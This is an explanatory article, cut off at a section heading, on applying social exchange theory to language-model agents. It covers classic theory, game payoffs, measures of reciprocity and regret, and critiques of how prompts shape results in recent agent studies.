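# Social exchange theory applied to AI agents: measuring reciprocity, fairness, trust and sanctions

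## What social exchange theory says and how it is tested on AI agents

Social exchange theory is a body of work in sociology and social psychology that explains social interaction as a trade of benefits and costs. According to the theory, people help a colleague or keep up a friendship partly because of what the other person has given them and partly because of what that person may give them in future. The benefits include advice, approval, company and prestige as well as money and goods. Sociologists and anthropologists developed the theory by studying people in offices, villages and small groups. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions and can send messages to one another, and have tried to measure reciprocity, fairness and trust in how these agents behave.

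### Origins

Marcel Mauss and Bronisław Malinowski described gift exchange in small-scale societies in the 1920s, before social exchange theory had its name. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Exchange Theory*, an essay by the American sociologist George Homans brought the approach into mainstream sociology. *Social Behavior as Exchange* (Homans, 1958) proposed treating all interaction between persons as an exchange of material and non-material goods.

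Homans began with the example of a pigeon that pecks a target in its cage. A psychologist feeds it corn, and it pecks again. It pecks more when it is hungry and less as it fills up or tires. Homans did not dwell on the idea that the pigeon trades pecks for corn, because the pigeon hardly affects what the psychologist does. In a real exchange, two parties each find the other's behaviour rewarding and adjust to it. Each also bears costs, and Homans defined profit as reward less cost.

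The fullest human case in the essay comes from Peter Blau's study of sixteen officials in a federal law-enforcement agency. The officials inspected firms and were often unsure what the regulations required. Asking the supervisor would have hurt their ratings, so they asked each other, although the rules nominally forbade it. The official who asked got help but had to admit that the other knew more, while the official who answered gained prestige but had their own work interrupted. One or two of the experts refused to help, and their colleagues did not like them much. Because it was unpleasant to keep admitting ignorance to the same expert, the less competent officials took many of their questions to people at their own level, exchanging help and liking in groups of two or three. Homans was interested in how these many small exchanges produced a stable pattern of who consulted whom.

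Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, defined social exchange as voluntary action that people take because of the returns they expect from others and usually get. This excludes a man who hands over his money at gunpoint, since he does not act voluntarily, and a donor who gives purely because conscience demands it, since he expects nothing from anyone. A donor who gives to beggars for their thanks, and stops when they no longer thank him, is taking part in an exchange.

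For Blau, social exchange differs from economic exchange because its obligations are unspecified. The buyer of a house pays $30,000, or signs a contract to pay that sum with interest over some years, and both sides know from the start what each owes. The host of a dinner party expects the guests to return the invitation some day, and a quick lunch would be a poor return for a formal dinner, but the host can neither bargain over the return nor enforce it. The host therefore has to rely on trust, whereas a bank that lends money for a house can take the house if the buyer doesn't pay. Blau thought that such trust grows in small steps. A worker helps a colleague a few times, loses little if the colleague does nothing in return, and risks more once the colleague has reciprocated. The benefits also lack an exact price. Blau insisted that this is a feature of the exchange itself, not a shortcoming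 of the sociologist's methods, because even the people involved could not say what a piece of advice is worth in units of approval.

Sociologists disagreed about why people repay favours. Alvin Gouldner had stressed a norm of reciprocity, a shared moral rule that one must return benefits. Blau held that the norm only reinforces people's existing wish to keep receiving them. Someone who borrows a neighbour's tools and never does a favour in return will find the tools harder to borrow next time, and other neighbours will become less friendly too, whether or not anyone believes in the norm. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour while a relationship continues. Their predictions differ when it is about to end, because there is nothing left to receive and only the norm gives a reason to repay. This is one reason experimenters look so closely at the last round of a game.

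Richard Emerson, the third of the theory's main developers, argued that researchers should study the exchange relation, a run of transactions between the same parties, rather than the single act or actor. His review article *Social Exchange Theory* (1976) became a standard reference. Studying a relation requires a record of both sides over time, because one generous act could open the relation, repay a debt or make up for an injury. Emerson also explained each party's power by the other's dependence on it. He regarded exchange as a frame of reference within which many theories can meet, rather than as one theory. Experiments on AI agents fit that description, since they measure properties that the theory names and at most test particular propositions about them, rather than the theory as a whole.

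### Forms of exchange

Later researchers distinguish three forms of exchange. In negotiated exchange, the parties agree on terms before anything changes hands, as the buyer and seller of a house do. In reciprocal exchange, each party gives separately, without agreeing on whether, when or how much the other will give back, as with the dinner party. In generalized exchange, the return comes from someone other than the receiver. In Blau's example, people give to a charity whose beneficiaries they never meet and earn the approval of their fellow donors.

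### What an AI agent leaves on record

In this research, an agent is a program that chooses actions and may send messages to other agents. It usually relies on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, made up of 24 games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In every round, the experimenters' software sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds, and all past moves, payoffs and messages. The model replies with a message to the other players, an action such as C or D, and a rationale of at most 120 tokens (words or parts of words). The software carries out the actions, works out the payoffs, and adds everything to the history for the next round.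 In the silent version of a game, the message stays empty, so that experimenters can compare the same game with and without talk.

Everything the agent does toward its partner is therefore recorded as text. Blau had to watch the officials and ask them to rate each other, so he could miss a glance or a remark in the corridor. Researchers can also read the agent's memory of its partner, because in this set-up it consists of the history in the prompt.

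The agent's action, message and rationale are not equally reliable as evidence. The action records what the agent did, and the message records what it told its partner, though the message may have been insincere. The rationale is the weakest evidence. Xie and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the computation that produced the choice, so they treat the rationale only as stated reasoning. Their prompt gives two more reasons for caution. The rationale comes last in the required format, so the model states its reason after writing its action, unless it has already reasoned in text that the log does not keep. They also prompt the agent to describe its strategy with words such as "cooperate", "retaliate", "forgive" and "exploit", so when these words appear in a rationale, it is partly because the prompt included them.

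The same prompt gives the agent the goal of maximising its own total payoff. An agent that defects may therefore simply be following instructions, and one that cooperates may be doing so to reach a higher total. Neither choice shows what the model would do without an assigned goal, which makes it harder to infer a preference for fairness from its moves. This is less of a problem for social exchange theory, since Blau already allowed that exchange can start from pure self-interest.

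Homans's pigeon example also applies to language models. A model that fills in a questionnaire about fairness is not in an exchange, because nobody's conduct depends on its answers. Strictly speaking, a model that plays against a script that always defects is not in one either, because its moves affect its own payoff but not the script's next move. Such opponents are useful as fixed points of comparison, but the theory describes two parties who respond to each other.

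### Four games

Most of the experiments use games, although Homans remarked that a real person is not apt to think like one of the theoretical antagonists of game theory. A game need not assume that anyone does, because it sets the players' possible actions and the payoff for each outcome but leaves open how they decide. Blau insisted that price is vague in social exchange, whereas a game assigns a number to every outcome. The obligation can still be unspecified, because in most of these games nothing binds a player to return anything.

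Researchers use the prisoner's dilemma more than any other game. Two players choose at the same time to cooperate (C), which benefits the partner but lowers one's own payoff, or to defect (D), which withholds that benefit. Xie and colleagues use a version with the following payoffs, with player A's first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

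A earns more in that round by defecting, whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. If both defect for this reason, they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, because a 5 and a 0 average 2.5 per round.

In the repeated version, the same pair plays ten rounds and sees all past moves, so each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Each player earns a total of 30 if both always cooperate and 10 if both always defect. Both know that the tenth round is the last. No reward or punishment can follow it, so a player who cares only about its own payoff will defect. If both foresee this, cooperating in the ninth round brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So if both players are strictly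 self-interested, this is common knowledge, and the end is known, both will defect in every round. The repeated game is interesting because of play that departs from this prediction.

In the ultimatum game, two players divide 10 units. The proposer names a split in whole units, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about their own payoff accepts 1, since the alternative is 0, and a proposer who expects this offers no more than 1. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 gives up 2 units to deprive the proposer of 8. Researchers read such a refusal as evidence that the responder cares about fairness or wants to punish the proposer.

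In the trust game, an investor sends an amount *a* to a receiver, the software triples it, and the receiver returns any amount *b* between 0 and 3*a*. The investor gains *b* − *a*, and the receiver keeps 3*a* − *b*. (Xie and colleagues give a payoff formula only for the investor; the receiver's follows from the rules.) If the investor sends 5, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 7, the investor gains 2 and the receiver keeps 8. If it returns nothing, the investor loses 5. A receiver who cares only about payoff and expects no future interaction returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, so neither gains from the tripling. In M3-Bench, six agents on a network, such as a ring, play this game with their neighbours, with *a* between 0 and 5.

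The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Five agents each receive an endowment of 10 units per round, and each decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all five, whatever each has put in. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ and the contributions of all five add up to *C*, the agent's payoff is

πᵢ = 10 − *c*ᵢ + 1.6 × *C* / 5.

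Each contributed unit thus returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.32 to its giver. Each player earns 16 if all five contribute everything and keeps 10 if nobody contributes. If four contribute everything and the fifth nothing, the pool grows from 40 to 64 and each player receives 12.8. The fifth also keeps its original 10, for a total of 22.8. The fifth is a free-rider, someone who shares in the common benefit without contributing to it. M3-Bench repeats the game for ten rounds, which gives the other players time to notice free-riding.

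The games correspond only roughly to the forms of exchange. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is reciprocal exchange even when the players talk beforehand, because nothing enforces their agreements. The trust game is a shortened form of reciprocal exchange. The ultimatum game comes closest to negotiated exchange, though its single take-it-or-leave-it offer allows little negotiation. The public goods game is close to generalized exchange because players neither contribute to a particular partner nor receive returns from one.

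### Six constructs

Payoffs and moves are visible; trust and fairness are not. Social scientists use the word construct for a property that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from indicators. An indicator is a number that researchers compute from the record of play, or that a judge assigns (in M3-Bench the judge is itself a language model). Xie and colleagues draw six constructs from social exchange theory:

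- Reciprocity: returning benefits to a partner who gave them, and harm to a partner who did harm.
- Distributive fairness: preferring outcomes in proportion to what each party contributed, and resisting exploitation.
- Trust and commitment: relying on a partner at the risk of loss, and honouring one's own promises.
- Cost-benefit sensitivity: choosing by expected payoff, with an eye to risk and to the alternatives given up.
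- Relational investment: accepting a short-term cost to build or preserve a relationship that may pay later.
- Norm enforcement: using shared rules, punishment and deterrence to keep others from exploiting the group or oneself.

Most of the six constructs on Xie and colleagues' list can be traced clearly to earlier theorists. Homans wrote about cost, profit and distributive justice, and Blau about trust, repayment and disapproval from neighbours. None of the constructs is about power, which was central to Emerson's work, although Xie and colleagues mention it when they introduce the theory. They present the list as a way of organising evidence about agents, and do not claim that agents have the psychology these words suggest in people.

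### A ten-round record

In an invented example, agents A and B play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Before every round, each sends the other a promise to cooperate.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's action | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | D | |
| B's action | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | |
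| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 31 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 26 |

A and B cooperate for three rounds. In round 4, A defects while B cooperates. In round 5, B defects while A cooperates. Both cooperate from round 6 to round 9, and A defects in round 10, when B has no move left to respond. Both promise to cooperate every round, so each defection also breaks a promise. A finishes with 31 and B with 26.

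The following sections use this record as the worked example for every two-agent measure. It is short enough to check by hand, and one of its moves fits more than one construct. B's defection in round 5 may be repayment in kind for round 4, a sanction meant to stop A from defecting again, or simply an attempt to collect 5 points from a partner who had promised to cooperate, and the recorded moves are the same in all three cases.

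## Reward, cost and dependence

In the ten-round record, A finished with 31 points and B with 26, but an AI agent cannot spend its points, so they may not be rewards in the sense used in social exchange theory. Researchers use "reward" to mean points named in a prompt, a score used in training, or the interest of the person or firm the agent works for.

### What counts as a reward

Most experiments use points, which the experimenters tell the model to maximise. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed during the game, so a good result in round 3 can affect round 4 only as text in the history that the model reads.

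Homans (1974), in *Elementary Forms of Social Behavior*, required the values in his theory to be a person's own, "not those that somebody else thinks he ought to have". A goal assigned by a prompt does not meet this condition. Homans allowed, however, that an observer can sometimes take values as given. A skilled carpenter, for example, wants the house to stand up, and a simple principle of rational choice explains most of what he does on the building site, whatever his past. If an agent maximises its assigned points, the same principle explains most of its moves, so they give little evidence about the parts of the theory that deal with learning and emotion.

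The training score comes closer to Homans's idea of reward. After a model has learned from text, developers have its answers scored and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, much as corn makes a pigeon more likely to peck again. But these scores come from human raters or automatic graders, not from the model's partner in the game. If training rewarded agreeable replies, a model may cooperate out of something like habit, whatever its partner does. To explain its behaviour in Homans's way, an experimenter would need its training history, which developers rarely publish in full.

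When a firm (the principal) uses an agent to negotiate, the reward that matters is the firm's profit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. One side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest group of models, 0.6% with mid-tier models and 0.0% with the strongest. Liang and Xu also separated the principal's actual cost of delay from the level of patience the principal writes into the agent's prompt, and found that a principal could gain by choosing the written level well. The theory therefore has to account for a reward that goes to someone outside the exchange. A bad contract hurts the firm, and the agent's conduct changes only if the firm rewrites the prompt or switches models.

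### Homans's six propositions

In shortened form, Homans's general propositions about individuals are:

1. Success: the more often a reward follows an action, the more likely the person is to repeat it.
2. Stimulus: if an action brought a reward in certain circumstances, the person is more likely to repeat it, or do something similar, in circumstances that resemble them.
3. Value: the more valuable the result is to the person, the more likely they are to act.
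4. Deprivation-satiation: the more often a person has recently received a reward, the less they value another unit of it.
5. Aggression-approval: people who miss an expected reward, or meet an unexpected punishment, become angry and more inclined to aggression, and its results become more valuable to them. People who get what they expected or more, or escape a punishment they expected, are pleased and more inclined to show approval.
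6. Rationality: a person chooses the action for which the value of the result, *V*, multiplied by the perceived probability of getting it, *p*, is greatest.

Homans illustrated the rationality proposition with a choice between a result worth 3 units with a one-in-four chance of success and a result worth 2 with an even chance. Multiplying value by probability gives 0.75 and 1, so the person chooses the second. He regarded this proposition as a summary of the first three and pointed out that it does not explain where *p*, the probability of success, comes from. For example, William of Normandy could not calculate his odds when he invaded England in 1066. Homans thought twenty years of almost unbroken victories explained the decision better.

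The cost of a choice depends on the alternatives given up. A buyer in a market can't spend the same money on something else, and in the prisoner's dilemma an agent that cooperates with a cooperator earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting, a cost of 2. Homans also defined expectation by outward events. People expect what they have received in similar circumstances, or what they have seen or heard that others received. Hearing about others' rewards matters for language models because a sentence in a prompt can create an expectation without any experience of the partner.

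### Alternatives, dependence and power

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley made the role of alternatives more exact in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) by using two standards. The comparison level is the outcome a person has come to expect from relationships, and it determines whether they are satisfied. The comparison level for alternatives is the outcome they could get from the best option outside the present relationship, and it determines whether they stay. An agent that expects 3 points a round, gets 2 from its partner and could get 1 elsewhere is dissatisfied but has reason to stay. The difference between its present outcome and its best alternative, here 1 point, measures its dependence on the partner.

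In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Emerson wrote his account of power as an equation between A's power over B, *P*, and B's dependence on A, *D*:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

The more B values what A provides, the more B depends on A, but this dependence falls if B can get it elsewhere. Power is therefore a property of the relationship between two agents, and an agent may have power over one partner and none over another.

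Suppose agent Y can trade with X or Z, while X and Z can trade only with Y. Each trade yields 10 points to divide in whole numbers, each agent can complete one trade per round, and an agent without a trade gets nothing. X offers Y an even split, and Z offers Y 4 points. Y's dependence on X is 5 − 4 = 1, and X's dependence on Y is 5 − 0 = 5. Each agent's power over the other equals the other's dependence on it, so Y has power of 5 over X, and X has power of 1 over Y. Z would get nothing if Y accepted X's offer, so it can raise its own to 6. X can answer with 7, and the bidding can continue until Y gets 9 and its partner gets 1. Y needs no special skill for this, because it can switch between X and Z, and they have no one else to trade with. If Y could trade with both in the same round, X and Z would no longer have to compete, and Y would lose its advantage.

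In the ten-round record, neither agent can leave, but each can secure at least 1 point a round by defecting, or 10 in all. A gained 21 points more than that minimum from the relationship, and B gained 16 more. A therefore depended more on B than B did on A, even though A took advantage of B. This is consistent with Emerson's definition, which concerns the power a party has, whether or not it uses it.

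### Three agents trading resources

Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, built a small trading society to test the theory's six propositions. They describe it as the first study of Homans's theory with language-model agents. Three Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each began with 5 units of three resources and received 15 more units of their own speciality every round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4 points and a set of all three 9 points. The agents' goal was to maximise the total value of what they held.

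Each round began with up to three turns of negotiation, in which agents could propose, accept or reject trades. These deals were not binding. The agents then decided simultaneously how much to hand over, and everyone saw the results afterwards. Each agent also kept a record of past dealings and a score from 1 to 5 for its feelings towards each partner. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment for ten rounds and repeated it five times.

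Agents gain by trading but can gain more by cheating. Leaving aside the starting stock, if no one trades, each agent's 15 new units are worth 15 points. If every agent keeps 5 of its new units and gives 5 to each partner, each has five full sets, worth 45 points. An agent that receives 5 units from each partner but sends nothing has five full sets and 10 extra units, worth 55 points in total, while each partner has five pairs, worth 20.

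Wang and colleagues report three main numerical results for the propositions:

- The median value of exchanges rose from 3.83 in the early phase to 6.00 in the middle phase. They interpret this as the success proposition at work.
- Agents accepted 70% of proposals when they were short of the resource on offer, and 23% when they had plenty. They count this as deprivation and satiation.
- After a breach worth up to 5, later trade fell by 33.3%. It fell by 65.1% after breaches of 5 to 10, and by 97% after breaches of 10 to 15. They take this as support for the aggression-approval proposition.

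Wang and colleagues describe the agents' behavior in general terms for the stimulus and rationality propositions, but do not measure either separately. Their evidence about the end of the game is less clear. They report falling exchange and more broken promises in the last rounds, illustrated by one representative run. Yet the median exchange value was highest in the last of the three phases, at 6.50, and they cite this figure in support of the value proposition.

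The study then changed the agents' instructions. Agents told to reason analytically had more variable results than agents told to rely on intuition and experience. Agents given a proself prompt, to maximise their own gain, ended with an average of 300.3 points (standard deviation 108.8), while agents given a prosocial prompt, to seek mutual benefit, averaged 343.0 (84.1). If the other settings were those of the main experiment, an agent that never traded would have ended with 195 points, and agents that shared everything equally would have had 495 each. On that assumption, the prosocial agents realised about half of the possible gain from trade and the proself agents about a third. Chance could easily produce the 42.7-point gap between the two groups, which is only about 1.2 times its standard error if each group had fifteen totals (five runs of three agents).

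Finally, Wang and colleagues extended the game to 20 rounds and compared the agents with people. Three graduate students each took one agent's place, alongside two agents programmed to withhold in round 10 everything they had promised. The students received $10 plus a sixth of a dollar per point. A language model played the student's part in parallel trials. Trade continued after the breach with both the students and the model, and settled at a fluctuating level. The result offers some evidence about how exchange recovers after a breach, but three people are too few to show that models and humans respond alike, and the comparison did not test the six propositions.

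### How much the prompts explain

Wang and colleagues conclude that their agent society validates all six propositions, but their published prompts already contained much of the behaviour they later observed.

| Finding | Instruction or information in the prompts | What the rules of the game favour anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Trades start small and grow | Probe with small trades early, then optimise exchanges | Caution at first, since deals do not bind |
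| Trade falls after a breach | Give priority to partners who keep promises, reduce trade with unreliable ones, stop after repeated failures | Some caution towards a partner who may cheat again |
| Breaches rise near the end | Betrayal rates have been higher near the end of the game | Cheating in the last round, when nobody can retaliate |
| Agents accept scarce resources more often | Work towards balanced sets of all three resources | The same pattern, because of the scoring |

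The finding about breaches is the most circular, because the negotiation prompt suggests a limit of one or two units for trade with a player who has broken an agreement. A fall in trade after a breach shows that the model follows this advice, but not whether it has any such tendency of its own. The growth from small to large trades has the same problem, as does the falling affinity score, since another prompt lists the kinds of betrayal that should lower it. The prompt for the exchange itself does leave the decision open, listing full cooperation beside partial and complete betrayal, and the exact gradient of 33.3%, 65.1% and 97% does not appear in the instructions. But the agents chose the size of their own breaches, so large breaches may have differed from small ones in timing or in what came before them.

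Even without the prompts, trading less with a cheat would be weak evidence of aggression. Homans meant that anger makes harming another person rewarding in itself, whereas an agent that stops sending goods to an unreliable partner may only be protecting its stock. Under his definition of expectation, a late breach is also hardly an unexpected punishment for an agent that has read that betrayal rises near the end.

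The acceptance rates are the strongest result. An agent with many units of its own resource gains only 1 point from another one, while a missing resource can turn a loose unit into part of a pair or a set. An agent that wants points should therefore accept what it lacks, with or without the advice about balance. The rates are good evidence that the agents respond to costs and benefits, but not that they become satiated, because the scoring rule already lowers the value of surplus units. To test satiation, experimenters would have to keep the points per unit constant and vary only how often the agent had recently received the resource.

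Removing the advice would help show whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, demonstrates this with a fake news experiment. The original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs, and 56.1% of them ended up believing the false stories, compared with 32.8% when that instruction was removed. Language models acting as judges flagged 50.6% of the prompts in the audit as steering agents towards the result, although their agreement with human judges was only moderate.

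In the trading society, one group of agents would receive the original prompts, a second would receive only the rules, the scoring and the history, and a third would receive reversed advice, such as to keep trading at full volume after a breach. In every group, a scripted partner would break its promise by a randomly chosen amount in a randomly chosen round. If trade fell in all three groups, advice could not explain the response. If it fell only under the original prompts, the result would reflect instruction-following. If it fell under the original and neutral prompts but not under the reversed one, the model would have a default tendency that instructions can override. Five runs would be too few to tell these cases apart reliably. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses 30 runs for each variant of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.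 Wang and colleagues paid roughly $35 per run, so 30 runs in each of three groups would cost about $3,150.

Even with a neutral prompt, testing the success proposition would require two otherwise similar partners, one of whom returns value more often, because exchange can grow over time for many reasons.

### Measuring sensitivity to costs and benefits

Cost-benefit sensitivity is the degree to which an agent's choices follow expected payoffs. One indicator is regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned with the best single action in every round, if its partner's moves had stayed the same:

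Regret = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the moves of the agent and its partner in round *t*, and *u* is the agent's payoff. In the ten-round record, B cooperated nine times and defected once. Constant defection against those moves would have earned A 9 × 5 + 1 = 46, so A's regret is 46 − 31 = 15. B's is 42 − 26 = 16.

This measure of regret can be badly misleading in a continuing relationship. Two agents that cooperate for all ten rounds have a regret of 20 each, while two that always defect earn a third as much and have no regret. The calculation assumes that a partner would go on cooperating with someone who always defects, but B's recorded moves fit a rule of cooperating first and then copying A's last move. Against that rule, constant defection earns 14 points, while the best plan, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth,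 earns 32. A's regret is then only 1, because defecting in round 4 brought 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Machine learning researchers call regret calculated this way policy regret. Computing it exactly requires knowing the partner's rule, which is one good reason to use scripted partners.

Another indicator measures how strongly choices respond to payoff differences. A common model gives the probability of cooperation as

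*P*(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*Δ)),

where Δ is the expected payoff from cooperating minus the expected payoff from defecting. The number *β* is the agent's sensitivity. At *β* = 0 the agent cooperates half the time whatever the stakes, and a large *β* means that it nearly always takes the better option. With *β* = 1 and Δ = −2, it cooperates about 12% of the time.

The ten-round record cannot be used to estimate *β* because its payoffs never change. If Δ covers only the current round, it is always negative, yet A cooperates eight times out of ten, so the estimate would have the wrong sign. Estimating *β* requires payoffs that vary and a Δ that includes future rounds. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 500 random scenarios per game, varying the returns, the length of the game, the initial inequality and the partner's rule,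 which the agent is told. This helps to distinguish an agent that cares about its partner's payoff from one that makes mistakes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) instead multiplies every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor. The best reply stays the same, so a strict maximiser would not change its moves, but an agent described by the formula above would choose more consistently as the stakes rose.

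Agents that understand payoffs do not always act on them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language models bargaining over several issues at once accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each issue was worth to the parties. A good overall payoff also does not show how an agent achieved it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language-model agents captured 62% of the available gains and people captured 59%, but they used substantially different strategies.

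### Experiments on alternatives and position

Few experiments vary what an agent could get elsewhere, and there appears to be no direct test of Emerson's rule on language-model agents. In Wang and colleagues' society, each of the three agents is the only producer of one resource and has the other two as partners, so all three depend on one another equally and the experiment does not test the rule.

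*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, defines a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement as the most valuable outcome it can get outside the negotiation. The parties can agree only on terms that give each of them more than its best alternative. In the example with X, Y and Z, if Z has offered 6 to Y, then X and Y can agree only on splits that give Y 7, 8 or 9.

The closest experiments change dependence in other ways. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studies hold-up, in which one party invests first and the other can then press for better terms because the money is already spent. It varies the contract terms that protect the investor, and its agents invested as theory predicts. Human participants followed theory less closely in a laboratory study it cites by Sloof and colleagues (2004), where investment stayed below the efficient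 level even when an outside option was valuable enough to set the price. However, the LLM agents played only once, so they had no ongoing relationship to leave.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) compares societies whose members have the same skills with societies whose members have complementary skills and so need each other more. Some ties lasted through periods of low payoff, and this pattern was stronger when skills were complementary. Thibaut and Kelley would expect this of partners with poor alternatives. But the change in skills affected all members at once, so the comparison cannot show whether the less dependent partner gets more.

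Liang and Xu's negotiations come nearer to that question, because an agent that loses more from delay depends more on settling soon. Among the factors that the experiment varied, the patience announced to the agents accounted for 90% of the variation in how they divided the gains. The division also depended on the model. Under the same style of prompt, when models negotiated with others from the same company, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An experiment that places language models in the positions of X, Y and Z should therefore rotate the models through all three. Adding a link between X and Z would provide the comparison, because every agent would then have two possible partners and Emerson's rule would give Y no advantage.

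## Direct reciprocity between two agents

In the ten-round record, B defects only once, in the round after A does. This looks like direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. But an agent can match its partner's previous move for several reasons, and one instance is weak evidence for any of them.

### Reciprocity, altruism, imitation and self-interest

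In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), Gouldner reduced the norm to two minimal demands: people should help those who have helped them and should not injure them. The duty is conditional, since nobody owes a return to a partner who has given nothing. Gouldner considered returning an injury ("an eye for an eye") a negative form of the norm. By this standard, A breaks the norm in round 4 by defecting against a partner that has cooperated three times, and B's defection in round 5 is an example of the negative form.

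An altruist, by contrast, helps regardless of what the partner has done, and would have cooperated in round 5. Imitation is harder to rule out, because in the prisoner's dilemma an agent that copies its partner's last move also repays help with help and harm with harm. This is a concern with language models because their training teaches them to continue patterns in text. An experimenter could separate imitation from reciprocity by swapping one agent's labels, so that L means cooperation for one agent and R means cooperation for the other. An agent that copied its partner's letter would then answer help with harm.

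A self-interested agent that looks ahead also repays help, except in the last round. B cooperates even in round 10, the last round, but an altruist or an imitator would also do this.

*Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society* (Diau, 2025), a theoretical paper, lists what an agent needs in order to reciprocate. The agent must tell its partners apart, use past dealings to estimate whether each will reciprocate, and adjust when it gives much more than it gets. In a two-agent game with the full history in the prompt, a model doesn't have to identify its partner or remember past moves, so such experiments mostly test the adjustment. They do not show whether anything in the model corresponds to the feeling of obligation that Diau ascribes to people. Models seldom mention such an obligation when they explain their choices. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining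 cooperation, models only occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason in repeated games.

### Measuring the response to a partner

Let *p* be the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, and *q* the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. The reciprocity contrast is

*r* = *p* − *q*.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name "degree of reciprocity". It is 1 for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It is 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects, since such an agent doesn't respond to its partner. The retaliation rate is 1 − *q*, the share of the partner's defections that the agent answers with a defection in the next round.

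| | Cooperation after partner cooperated (*p*) | Cooperation after partner defected (*q*) | Reciprocity contrast | Retaliation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/1 = 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | 8/8 = 1 | 0/1 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Round 1 follows no earlier move, so it does not count. A's defection in round 10 does not count either, because B had no chance to respond to it. Counting it would lower B's retaliation rate to 0.5.

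A's contrast is negative partly because A cooperated in round 6, just after B defected. But B was retaliating for A's own defection, and A may have accepted that response. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) avoids this problem by counting retaliation only against unprovoked defections. Under that rule, A's retaliation rate is undefined rather than 0, because A never faced an unprovoked defection.

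The contrast can also hide large differences between agents. An agent that always returns help and overlooks half of all defections has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.5. An agent that returns help half the time and never overlooks a defection has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0. Both have a contrast of 0.5, though most partners would much prefer the agent that always returns help. Researchers should therefore report *p* and *q* as well as the contrast.

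When actions come in degrees, a slope replaces the contrast. In a gift-exchange game, an employer pays a wage *w*, and a worker then chooses an effort *e*, which costs the worker something and benefits the employer. If they meet only once, a worker who cares only about payoff makes the least possible effort at any wage. Reciprocity appears as a positive slope *β* in the line that best fits the data:

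*e* = *α* + *βw*, with *β* = Σ(*w* − *w̄*)(*e* − *ē*) / Σ(*w* − *w̄*)²,

where *w̄* and *ē* are the average wage and effort. If wages of 2, 4, 6 and 8 bring efforts of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the slope is 6/20 = 0.3, so each extra unit of wage brings 0.3 units of effort. Copying is a less likely explanation here, because wage and effort are different things on different scales. The experimenter should set the wages at random, however. An employer who raises pay after a good round would also produce a positive slope, even if the worker paid no attention to the wage.

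The ten-round record has no wages, but the same formula applies if cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Fitting each agent's move to its partner's previous move gives a slope of 1 for B and −0.25 for A, so the reciprocity contrast is this slope in a game with two actions.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives an example of a graded response. Two agents each choose a quantity, and agent 1 earns *x*₁(15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), so choosing a larger quantity lowers the partner's profit. When the experimenters set the partner's quantity to 5.625, the agent chose 5. When they cut it to 2.5, the agent chose 3.75. The paper describes the first choice as retaliation and the second as forgiveness. But the most profitable response to 5.625 was about 4.69, so an agent with no wish to retaliate would have chosen nearly the same quantity. The second choice is better evidence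 of reciprocity, because the agent accepted about 33 when it could have earned about 39 by choosing 6.25. It may still have expected restraint to raise its profit in later rounds.

### What counts as forgiveness

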